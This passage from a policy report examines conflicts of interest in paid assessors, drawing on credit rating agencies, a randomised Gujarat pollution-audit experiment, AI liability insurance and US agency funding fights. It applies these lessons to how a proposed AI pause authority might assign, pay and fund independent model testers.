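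### Evidence from large issuers and competition

If agencies were protecting future fees, they should have rated their largest customers' securities most generously. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan tested this in 2012 by comparing mortgage securities from large and small issuers. During the 2004–2006 boom, tranches sold by large issuers offered higher yields than similar tranches sold by small ones, and they later lost more of their value. Investors apparently suspected that large issuers had received inflated ratings and asked for some compensation. Capital rules still gave a bank holding such a security the full benefit of its rating.

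In a 2011 paper, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied how competition affected corporate bond ratings, using the fact that Fitch's market share grew more in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. Competition normally pushes companies to serve their customers better, and the agencies' paying customers were issuers, who wanted high ratings.

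Leniency also seems profitable. Moody's and Fitch once recalibrated some of their ratings, which gave clients better grades, and *Do rating agencies benefit* reports that both then earned larger fees and gained market share. In this report's earlier model, B (the income lost through a strict decision) was clearly above zero for a rating agency.

### A test using payments in India

Since 2010, Indian rating agencies have had to disclose which of the companies they rate also pay them for other services, such as advice on managing risk. Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (2018). Companies that bought other services had ratings about three notches higher than others in the same industry, but large and profitable companies were more likely to buy such services.

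To remove that difference, the researchers compared ratings that several agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. About nine-tenths of the original gap therefore came from differences between the companies or agencies. The remaining effect was larger for companies near an important rating threshold, and was about a full notch for companies just below one whose ratings differed between agencies.

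The companies that paid for other services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating. If the agencies had just learned more about these companies while advising them, fewer defaults should have justified the higher ratings. This makes the Indian study stronger evidence of bias than a comparison of ratings alone. It doesn't prove that anyone bought a rating, and Baghai and Becker say they have no evidence of such deals. The comparison relies on companies with more than one rater, which supplied only 19 per cent of the observations.

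### Why issuer-pays was not the only cause

Issuers had paid for corporate bond ratings since the 1970s without a similar disaster. Between 1983 and 1996, the average downgrade of corporate bonds never exceeded 1.6 notches in any year. Moody's average downgrade of structured securities, which include mortgage securities and CDOs, was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. Something about these products must have made the conflict of interest more damaging or caused rating errors independently.

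A bank could adjust a mortgage security until it just qualified for AAA, whereas an ordinary company can't redesign itself to get a better rating. Any weakness in the agency's model could therefore affect deal after deal. The models had serious weaknesses. A model that Moody's introduced in 2003 for better-quality mortgages simulated 1,250 economic scenarios in which house prices rose by about 4 per cent a year on average. By early 2009, national prices had fallen 31 per cent from their peak. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists poor models, too few staff, the drive for market share and pressure from banks among the causes of the bad ratings.

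Some of the best-informed investors made the same mistake. According to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch wrote off a combined $93.4 billion on CDOs backed by mortgage securities and similar assets. AIG, an insurer, had used its own models as well as the agencies' ratings. It had a strong incentive to avoid such a loss, so at least part of the error was probably honest.

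In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the head of Moody's defended the company by saying that economic conditions had deteriorated in an "unprecedented and unanticipated way". "Unprecedented" is more convincing than "unanticipated". In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a separate company within the same group, predicted that national house prices would probably fall in 2007 and that nearly 20 metropolitan areas would see a crash, but the rating division kept awarding Aaa grades.

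Model error and commercial pressure can also reinforce each other. An agency loses business when its model is too strict, which gives it a reason to find the mistake, but it gains business when the model is too lenient, so it may not notice anything wrong until the bonds fail.

### Whether reputation keeps raters honest

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that an agency depends on investors' trust and would be foolish to risk it for one customer, since a fee of $135,000 is tiny compared with billions of dollars in annual revenue. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, doubts that the need for trust is enough to restrain agencies, because their profits depend on attracting issuers who want the highest rating possible, and many investors can't correct for the resulting bias.

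The comparison with one fee also understates what an agency risked by refusing to lower its standards. A large bank brought many deals, and the agency could lose its share of a whole market. Moody's share of CDO ratings fell from over 90 per cent to 60–70 per cent in 2003 and 2004, then returned to over 90 per cent by late 2005. Market share could evidently change quickly, though these figures don't show why it did.

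Investors couldn't easily abandon the agencies after 2008 either, because laws and contracts still referred to their ratings. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle a Justice Department lawsuit over its ratings. Its main competitor, Moody's, reached a similar settlement of nearly $864 million, about four months of its 2014 revenue from ratings (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's*). Both companies survived a failure that should have ruined them if reputation were a strong enough discipline.

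### Why investor-paid raters can also be lenient

The rules that rewarded high ratings gave investors as well as issuers a reason to want them, so charging investors instead might not have removed the pressure for lenient ratings. Under capital charges that US insurers have used, $100 million of bonds rated BBB- required $1.3 million of capital, while the same amount rated BB+, one notch lower, required $4.6 million. An insurer that wanted the higher yield of a risky bond could therefore benefit from a lenient rating.

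*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) examined ratings from Egan-Jones, a small American agency that investors paid. In data from 2013 to 2015, Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds with higher yields, after adjusting for other features of the bond and issuer. The effect was stronger near the investment-grade boundary and did not appear in Moody's ratings. Higher yields normally signal higher risk, so this looks like leniency, though Egan-Jones might instead have believed that the market was overestimating the risk of those bonds.

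However, Fazeli cites a 2016 study that found Egan-Jones responded faster than Moody's to changing conditions and treated good and bad news more evenly. Having investors pay for ratings may therefore improve some aspects of raters' work without removing the incentive to inflate ratings.

An investor may also want a rating to be too low. In an experiment by Tang, Peytcheva and Li, reported in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, graduate business students played rating analysts. They gave higher ratings when an important client would profit from a rise in the company's securities, and lower ratings when the client had bet on a fall. The bias was smaller if the company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. Students have less to lose than professional analysts, but the situation was realistic. The SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in 2013 for false statements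 in its application for official recognition, and said that staff had known some clients' investment positions. The SEC did not have to show that any rating was biased.

### How the agencies are paid today

Issuers still choose and pay the large agencies for most ratings. Reformers have proposed that a public body assign the raters, but reforms after 2008 focused on disclosure and on limiting particular conflicts. For instance, an American agency may no longer rate a structured product that it helped to design. The Moody's group still sells other services, which brought in $1.1 billion in 2014, compared with $2.4 billion from ratings.

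The old problem has reappeared in private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make to companies without a public bond sale. An insurer may need a rating to work out how much capital to hold against such a loan, but often only the parties to the deal see the rating. Outsiders can't compare it with a market price, as they could in 2007, or easily tell whether the borrower approached several agencies. In 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, warned that smaller agencies might be inflating ratings of private investments held by American life insurers. The accuracy of these ratings will remain uncertain until the loans go through a serious downturn.

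### What the ratings case implies for a pause authority

The damage from industry funding is clearest where the payer can choose another assessor. AI developers would have no such choice under a compulsory pause authority. The ratings record is therefore strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators, but only weak evidence against funding a single government authority through a compulsory charge.

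A law could still recreate the problem below the level of the authority by letting developers choose among licensed testers. Suppose that each tester has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability, and that the testers make errors independently. If a company can try three testers in private and submit only the best result, the chance of a false pass rises to 27 per cent. If all three must report directly to the authority and one warning is enough to trigger a review, the danger goes unnoticed only when all three miss it, which happens once in a thousand cases. This rule would also produce more false alarms. If each tester wrongly raises a warning for 10 per cent of safe models, 27 per cent of safe models would face a review.

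Extra testers help much less if they all use the same methods. The rating agencies, and many of the banks that bought the bonds, underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. AI testers who relied on the same standard tests could similarly all miss the same problem, so an authority would need some of them to use different methods.

The authority should also count every payment from a developer to a tester, because the Indian rating agencies favoured companies that paid them for other work. If it counted only testing fees, it would miss cases where a tester receives no fee for an evaluation but depends on the developer for consulting contracts or free computing power.

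Finally, testers might not be strict even if someone other than the developer paid them. If businesses could buy cheaper insurance for AI systems that had passed a test, they would share the developer's interest in a pass, just as insurers gained from high ratings on risky bonds. An authority that gave test results legal force would have to check the tests itself, which Congress had forbidden the SEC to do with ratings.

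## Separating who pays from who picks the tester

A pause authority would probably rely on outside testers and auditors, because it would struggle to hire enough experts. The developer could choose and pay the tester, as a bond issuer does with a rating agency. The authority could assign one and send the developer the bill. Or someone who would lose money in an accident, such as the developer's insurer, could choose the tester.

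A developer can pay the full cost of a test without having any say in who carries it out. People often treat payment and choice as one problem because the same party usually does both, but a field experiment in India tested an arrangement that separated the two.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, made a false report grounds for losing a certificate, and barred auditors from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row.

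The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for new rules, which ran for two years:

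- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised the money, so the plants didn't pay.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew about these checks but not where they would fall.
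- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

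| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while repeat checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though judging by the first two rows, some auditors seem to have still been skewing their results.

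Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings shrinks it to 0.11 or 0.14 standard deviations.

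The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 per cent. Honest reports changed behaviour where plants expected a severe penalty. An AI developer would have little reason to respond to an accurate test if it believed the authority would never order a halt.

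### What the experiment can and cannot single out

The design measures the combined effect of the four changes. Every plant in the treated group had an assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed or whether random assignment alone would have produced honest reports.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee or a bribe and still invent the readings. With repeat checks alone, plants would still hire their auditors, who would then have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. If plants could bargain over the price of an assigned audit, the fee might again fall below the cost of the work.

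The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, however, so this estimate depends on their assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed.

Some audit firms in the study worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the treated plants than at the others. The improvement therefore didn't come just from hiring better auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where an authority would have to draw on the few testers who already exist.

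Other features of the experiment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams looking for a dangerous capability in an AI model may disagree because one is better at drawing it out. AI testers also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for audits that require this kind of initial learning. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and checkers to start colluding.

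### Why credit ratings never got assigned raters

The US Congress came close to applying the same idea to credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have created a board under the SEC to assign a rating agency to each new structured product, such as a mortgage security. Investors would have held a majority of the seats, and issuers, rating agencies and an independent member would each have had at least one. Franken (2013), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, wrote that assignments would depend at first on an agency's capacity and expertise, and later on its record as well. An accurate agency would get more business, and smaller agencies could compete with the big three, which issued about 91 per cent of structured ratings.

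According to Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, the rating industry protested against the board, and Representative Barney Frank removed the provision during negotiations between the Senate and the House because he thought its consequences were too uncertain. Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then set up an assignment system by rule. But under the text in U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), the SEC had to act only as it found "necessary or appropriate", and it could adopt another system if that would serve investors better.

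The SEC published its study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study compared an assignment board, changes to an existing disclosure programme, and other ways of paying raters. It recommended a roundtable to discuss these options but did not choose one.

The study raised the serious objection that issuers could still hire other agencies to add to the assigned rating, so shopping might continue. It also warned that some agencies might refuse to take part. At the May 2013 roundtable, an S&P representative said that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepted that assignment would stop shopping but worried about the assigning body's own conflicts of interest, since its junior staff might hope for well-paid jobs in the industry.

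The alternatives had problems too. The disclosure programme made issuers share their data so that agencies they had not hired could publish competing ratings. By the time of the SEC's study it had produced only one or two such ratings, unsurprisingly, since an agency would be working unpaid and might annoy a future customer. Someone at the roundtable proposed barring an agency from rating two deals in a row for the same issuer. Dyess replies that the agency would still try to please the issuer to get hired for the deal after next.

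Nobody has tried assignment, so none of this shows that it fails. The objection about extra ratings is right that they would create a loophole, but an AI law could close it by giving legal force only to the assigned test. Developers could commission any number of other tests but would have to hand over every result. A legislature that wants assignment should write it into the law, because ordering a study of it gives opponents years to weaken the proposal.

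### AI verifiers that developers would hire

Most American proposals for AI let developers choose their own tester. They rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check whether developers meet safety goals. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators.

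*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that submits to a private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. A strict verifier could lose a client to a more lenient one, and because the system is voluntary, the client could also leave it altogether.

The most important plan for a pause authority is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. In September it was still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require a frontier developer to retain an IVO for continuous assessment and give it access to unredacted records at any time if, over three years, the developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10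 billion on AI development. Smaller developers would have lighter duties and would not need an IVO.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary would therefore be a pause authority, and could order a halt after a warning from a firm the developer had hired.

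The bill tries to protect that firm's independence. To get a licence, IVOs would have to disclose their sources of income and demonstrate independence from the AI industry. They could lose it if models they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the fault and the developer had ignored their advice. Congress's audit office would report on their independence every year. But it would be hard for an IVO to be independent of the industry when its only possible clients for this work are a handful of AI companies.

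The standard that IVOs would apply also leaves much more room for judgement than a pollution limit, because they would assess whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who wanted to keep a client could take a generous view of the benefits without falsifying anything.

A Connecticut law from spring 2026 creates a pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. California's SB 813, which offered more legal protection, failed in the 2026 session. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The FRONTIER Act would create its own annual audit. The developer would again retain the auditor and could pay it, but neither could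 hold a financial interest in the other. The act would also bar states from imposing new audit duties of this kind, a clause aimed partly at the Illinois law.

Some evaluators charge AI developers for their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse to let it test the next model.

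### The case for letting developers choose and pay

Supporters of IVOs reasonably argue that private verifiers can hire quickly, pay market salaries and change their tests as fast as models change, while an agency's fixed rules go out of date. Since nobody knows the best way to test a frontier model, several competing bodies might discover more than a single regulator would. Ball adds that a private body could pass safety information between companies that are wary of sharing it directly because of antitrust law. Developers would pay for verification, so it would not have to wait for Congress to fund it.

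A developer may also be more open with a verifier it trusts, just as issuers seem to have shared more private information with the agencies they paid. And the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that proved too lenient.

This last safeguard may not deter leniency, because catastrophes are rare and the loss of a client is immediate. Suppose a verifier would lose a client worth $20 million a year if it wrote a strict report, while a lenient one would add 2 percentage points to its yearly chance of losing its licence. The verifier would then gain from leniency unless its licence were worth more than $1 billion ($20 million divided by 0.02). Few testing firms are worth that much. The licence would be a better deterrent if repeat checks uncovered poor work before an accident did. If those checks raised the chance of losing the licence to 50 per cent, a licence worth more than $40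 million would be enough.

Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, and they still reported false readings on a large scale. If the authority assigned the verifier, developers would lose only the freedom to choose one, and most of the advantages that supporters claim for IVOs would remain, including private salaries, competing methods and industry money.

### Letting insurers do the choosing

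AI Frontiers objects to IVOs on similar grounds and suggests mandatory liability insurance instead. Developers would have to buy cover for the harm their models might cause. An insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay claims from its own capital, whereas a rating agency kept its fee even when it overrated a bond.

A LawAI post adds an argument from fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects its neighbours as well as its owner, so owners spend too little on fire safety. A company that insures the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Similarly, an insurer that covered most frontier developers might fund safety research that no single developer would pay for.

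Insurers aren't ready for this role, however. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they can't see which models their customers use, for what purposes, or whether the promised controls exist, so they can't tell whether companies take more risks because they're insured or whether the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy insurance. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems.

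Better information would fix some of this, but not the problem of a catastrophe that causes losses larger than the insurer's capital. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, which is the most it can lose, and a new test would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The table shows what the test is worth each year to the insurer and to everyone who would bear the loss.

| Size of the accident | Value of the test to the insurer | Value to society |
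|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $50 million | $5 billion |

For accidents up to $10 billion, the insurer has the right incentive. For the largest accident, it would pay only a hundredth of what the test is worth, because it would be bankrupt after the first $10 billion. Its price could make sense for its own business and still reflect only 1 per cent of the danger. Ten such insurers together would still cover only a tenth.

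Capital markets could add money, which would raise the ceiling but not remove it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn regular payments from a developer but can lose their investment if a defined disaster occurs. Regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount of these bonds as a condition of a licence.

Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory government programme in which developers would pay a risk-priced fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it used. The state can absorb far larger losses than any insurer, though no budget could compensate for the worst outcomes feared from AI. A government that took on this risk would need its own testers to know what it was insuring. If the fees paid for those testers, a halt to training would end their funding.

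Mandatory insurance could give private companies something close to the power to order a halt. If a developer couldn't train a model without insurance and every insurer refused, training would stop with no public finding and perhaps no appeal. But if one lenient insurer agreed, the developer would buy from it, and an insurer that expected a disaster to bankrupt it anyway might be willing to collect premiums until then.

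Insurance is still useful for losses that insurers can pay, such as fraud or a limited cyberattack. Some of the controls that prevent these losses would also reduce the chance of a larger disaster, and insurers' claims records would give a pause authority evidence it could not easily collect itself. But the authority should still choose who tests for catastrophic risk.

### A procedure for assigning testers

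The Gujarat reform can be adapted to AI in five steps.

1. **Pool the money.** All payments for testing go into one fund that the authority controls. Testers may not take other money, consulting work or free computing power from the developers they assess. The fund buys the computing power they need.

2. **Assign the tester.** The authority draws at random from qualified testers with free capacity. A developer may object to a specific conflict, such as a tester's work for a rival, but not to a reputation for strictness. Assignments last two or three years, so that testers can learn the developer's systems, and then rotate.

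3. **Fix the fee.** The authority estimates what a thorough test costs and adds a modest margin. The fee is the same whether the model passes or fails. Testers should not have to bid for work on price, since the cheapest test may be one that nobody carried out properly.

4. **Recheck a sample.** A separate team that never takes first assignments repeats a fifth of the tests, chosen at random after the tester has reported. If a tester falsified 10 results out of 50, a recheck of 10 would catch at least one of them 92 per cent of the time. It would catch a single false result only 20 per cent of the time, so the authority should always recheck the few results that would justify a halt. The team should also run some tests with different methods, to find dangers that the original test could not detect.

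5. **Publish the error rates.** The authority reports how often each tester missed a danger and how often it raised a false alarm, along with the number of tests behind each figure. It should keep the two rates separate, because a tester could otherwise hide missed dangers behind a low rate of false alarms. With only a few frontier developers, it may take several years to tell a careless tester from an unlucky one. Once the record is long enough, the authority can give more assignments to the most accurate testers, as Franken planned to do with rating agencies.

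## Choosing between public money and an industry levy

A legislature can fill the fund that pays the testers through taxes or a levy on developers. Tax funding shifts leverage over the authority's income from developers to politicians, whom developers lobby. A levy is usually steadier and often comes with better salaries, but staff may come to defer to the companies that fund their pay. Events in the United States since 2025 have shown how much harm politicians can do, even to agencies funded mostly by fees.

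### The FDA's layoffs and shutdown in 2025

On 1 April 2025 the US health department began laying off about 3,500 FDA employees, nearly a fifth of the agency. The department said it would spare inspectors and the reviewers of drugs, devices and food. But it dismissed many of their support staff, including people who booked inspectors' travel, and later had to call some back. In February it had dismissed recently hired medical device reviewers, whose salaries came partly from company fees, and then asked many of them to return.

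Congress had not cut the FDA's appropriation before these layoffs. The administration decided not to employ some of the people whom Congress and the companies were paying for. The layoffs also put the fees at risk, because triggers tie them to public spending on drug review.

The government shutdown that autumn exposed a different weakness. Congress failed to pass a budget in time, and most agencies had no new money from 1 October to 12 November. The FDA used fees left over from earlier years to keep reviewing applications that companies had already paid for. But it could not accept new applications that required a fee, even from companies ready to pay, because Congress has to authorise the agency each year to collect and spend its fees.

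A pause authority with savings could keep its inspectors at work through such a gap. Otherwise, it would have to rely on a US law that lets agencies continue work needed to protect life or property, and its staff would not be paid until the shutdown ended. Checking that a halted data centre stayed halted would probably qualify, but routine testing might not. Developers could then keep training models that nobody was examining.

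### The small budget of the US AI testing centre

The closest thing to a federal AI tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it and moved its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Developers submit models to it voluntarily, and it can't order anyone to stop.

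For the 2026 fiscal year Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, $492 million more than the president had requested, according to Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million of this on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million on CAISI, which left the centre with no guaranteed minimum.

The centre's $10 million budget is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives each year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a technical employee cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 25 and leave nothing for computing.

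Few people in Washington argued openly for keeping the centre so small. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In April, members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). OpenAI also urged policymakers to give the centre more money. Drug companies have lobbied for a larger FDA appropriation, so industry influence doesn't always shrink a public budget. But CAISI has no power to stop a model, and a developer might be less willing to support funding for an agency that could.

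This support had produced little by December. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to vote the money later. The president's budget for 2027 proposed cutting NIST, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills for 2027 on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Funding levels for the rest of the year are unsettled, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by Stand Up for Science Foundation, a group that campaigns for research funding. An agency with such uncertain funding can hardly sign a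 two-year contract for computing power or offer an engineer a secure job.

The centre's leadership was even less secure than its budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director, Collin Burns, who left within days. Officials pushed Burns out for having worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). If that is right, recruitment will probably be difficult, since most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that builds them. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

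The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November the administration had renamed it, with "Super Intelligence" in the new name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the White House would alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

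The evidence about the new reporting line comes from two anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Still, the centre lost two directors and its public reports while its allocation stayed at $10 million, so a guaranteed budget would not have prevented any of this.

### Dismissing the head of an independent agency

Congress used to protect some regulators from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss their leaders. The president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that this protection was unconstitutional. It overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision that had been the legal basis for the independence of such agencies.

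According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone leading an agency that exercises it. The Court declined to define executive power fully, but it included carrying out a law's commands against private parties, issuing binding rules and suing in federal court. This reasoning would apply to a pause authority, because an order to stop training a model is an act against a private party.

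On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld protection from dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. The ruling in Slaughter formally concerned only the FTC, but according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), it allows presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. The Court left open how far the president can dismiss officials below the top, so a law protecting an authority's chief tester would face a legal challenge whose outcome is uncertain.

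The choice between public money and a levy matters less when the regulator would not be independent anyway. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give the power to suspend a model to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can already dismiss.

Congress can still control how an agency makes its decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or requiring more than a simple majority to act. It warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting. That would be a serious problem if a pause authority needed four out of five votes to order a halt. A better rule would require four votes to lift a halt or to reject the testers' recommendation to impose one.

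The law should also settle what happens when seats are empty. In January 2025 the president removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left the board with two of its five members, too few to decide cases. If existing halts stayed in force whenever a pause authority lacked enough members to act, a president could not end them just by removing members. But these rules would not force a president's appointees to order a new halt.

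### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money from the central bank

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to police lending and other financial services, it tried to free the bureau entirely from yearly budget politics by letting its director request money directly from the Federal Reserve. The director could ask for whatever was reasonably necessary, up to 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Banks paid no fees to the bureau, and Congress did not have to vote on its budget.

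A group of payday lenders argued that this broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in May 2024. The majority held that a law counts as an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it, even if the funding doesn't expire every year. Congress could therefore give a pause authority permanent funding, though a later Congress could still change or end it.

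The bureau's opponents then reduced its income in other ways. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter because it already had enough. He could do this because the Federal Reserve transfers money only when the director requests it. In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent, which almost halved the maximum the bureau could request.

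In November 2025 the Justice Department went further and argued that the Federal Reserve had nothing to transfer to the bureau. By law, the bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The department read "earnings" as profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses since 2022. A federal judge rejected the argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

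The arrangement protected the bureau from an unfriendly Congress for more than a decade, but not from its own director. A law funding a pause authority could close these gaps by transferring a set amount on a fixed date without requiring a request, drawing it from a source that cannot fall to zero, and letting a court enforce the transfer. A president who wanted the authority to be inactive could still appoint someone who left the money unspent.

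### A levy on the companies that need honest audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after auditors had missed large frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Listed companies provide most of its money through a levy in proportion to their market value, with the smallest exempt, and brokers pay the rest. An auditor may not give a clean opinion on a company's accounts until it has checked that the company owes none of the levy, so companies have a strong reason to pay on time.

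The board inspects accounting firms, but thousands of companies and brokers pay the levy. Four large firms audit most big American companies. Even if the board disciplined all four at once, the levy would still come in. A pause authority could similarly separate its income from AI developers by charging large business customers of AI models, though those customers would also lose something in a halt.

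The levy also allowed the board to pay far more than most government agencies. Its chair used to earn more than $670,000 a year, well above the salary of the head of the SEC, which supervises the board. But a regulator can pay well without a levy. Congress approves the SEC's budget each year and still exempts it from the general federal pay scale. A tax-funded pause authority could have the same exemption.

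High salaries at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board did not prevent leaks to the industry it regulates. Between 2015 and 2017, people who had left the board for KPMG, or who hoped to work there, gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. An AI developer with advance notice of its tests could gain a similar advantage.

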